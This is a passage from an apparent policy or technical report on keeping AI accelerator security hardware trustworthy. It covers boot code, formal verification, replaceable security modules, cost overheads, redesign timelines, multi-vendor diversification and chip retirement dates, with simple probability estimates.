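| Planned retirement | Risks that build up with age | Replacing working chips, or moving them to other work |

Keeping boot code small is becoming harder because quantum-resistant checks and some protections against rollback add to it. In Caliptra, for example, only read-only code can set the version fuses, so that compromised firmware can't raise the minimum version (CHIPS Alliance). There are good reasons to put each of these functions in read-only code, but each adds code that could contain a permanent bug.

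Formal verification can help keep a chip trustworthy. Engineers state mathematically what a design must do, and a program checks whether it does so for every possible input and state. Intel says this can also prove that a correction introduces no new problem. But large designs are very hard to check because the number of possible states grows so fast with the size of the design. A design with only 100 bits of memory has about 10³⁰ possible states.

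A proof also covers only the property that the engineers chose. They might have proved that Milan's boot code always checks AMD's signature before running firmware, which was true even though the boot code didn't check the decrypted code.

With a replaceable security module, designers don't have to get everything right at fabrication. Petrie and Aarne discuss replacing a server's network card with a security device that could check the data passing through it without relying on the accelerator's firmware. If the device's keys leaked, or it could not check quantum-resistant signatures, the owner could install a new one and keep the accelerator. But a retrofitted device is easier to separate from the accelerator than one on the same chip. Someone the auditor trusts would also have to watch each replacement, or the owner might install a device whose keys they know.

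It is uncertain how much extra cost owners would accept. Petrie and Aarne guess that a 1–2% increase would typically be a significant burden. The threshold might be 5% if regulations required the equipment and 20% with high-level support.

Building the protection into the accelerator would take longer. They roughly estimate that changing all the leading designs would take 1 to 4 years, and that the new chips would then take 2.7 to 3.9 years to displace the old ones. If work began in late 2026, the replacement would finish between mid-2030 and late 2034. The same delay would probably apply to other changes in fixed hardware, such as a new signature check in an accelerator's boot code.

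Buying chips from several makers limits the damage from any one break. If half the company's machines use one design and half another, the auditor can reject the broken half while the other keeps working. With two independent designs and the assumed 5% rate, the chance that both are broken after ten years is about 16%, compared with 40% for a single design. But the chance that at least one is broken rises to 64%, so the company should expect to lose half its trusted capacity at some point. The designs may not be independent, since the TEE.fail attack worked on both Intel and AMD processors.

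Setting a retirement date for a chip requires no new hardware. If each unbroken design has a 5% chance of being broken each year, about 81% of designs are still unbroken after four years and 74% after six. At 10%, the figures are 66% and 53%. If the auditor wanted at least a 75% chance that a design was still unbroken, it could rely on a chip for a little over five years at the lower rate, but for less than three at the higher one.

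After that date, the owner could still use the chip for work that doesn't need an attestation report, although inspectors might have to keep track of it under an international agreement. The auditor should set the date at the time the chip enters service, because the owner will have a strong reason to ask for another year once it depends on the chip.
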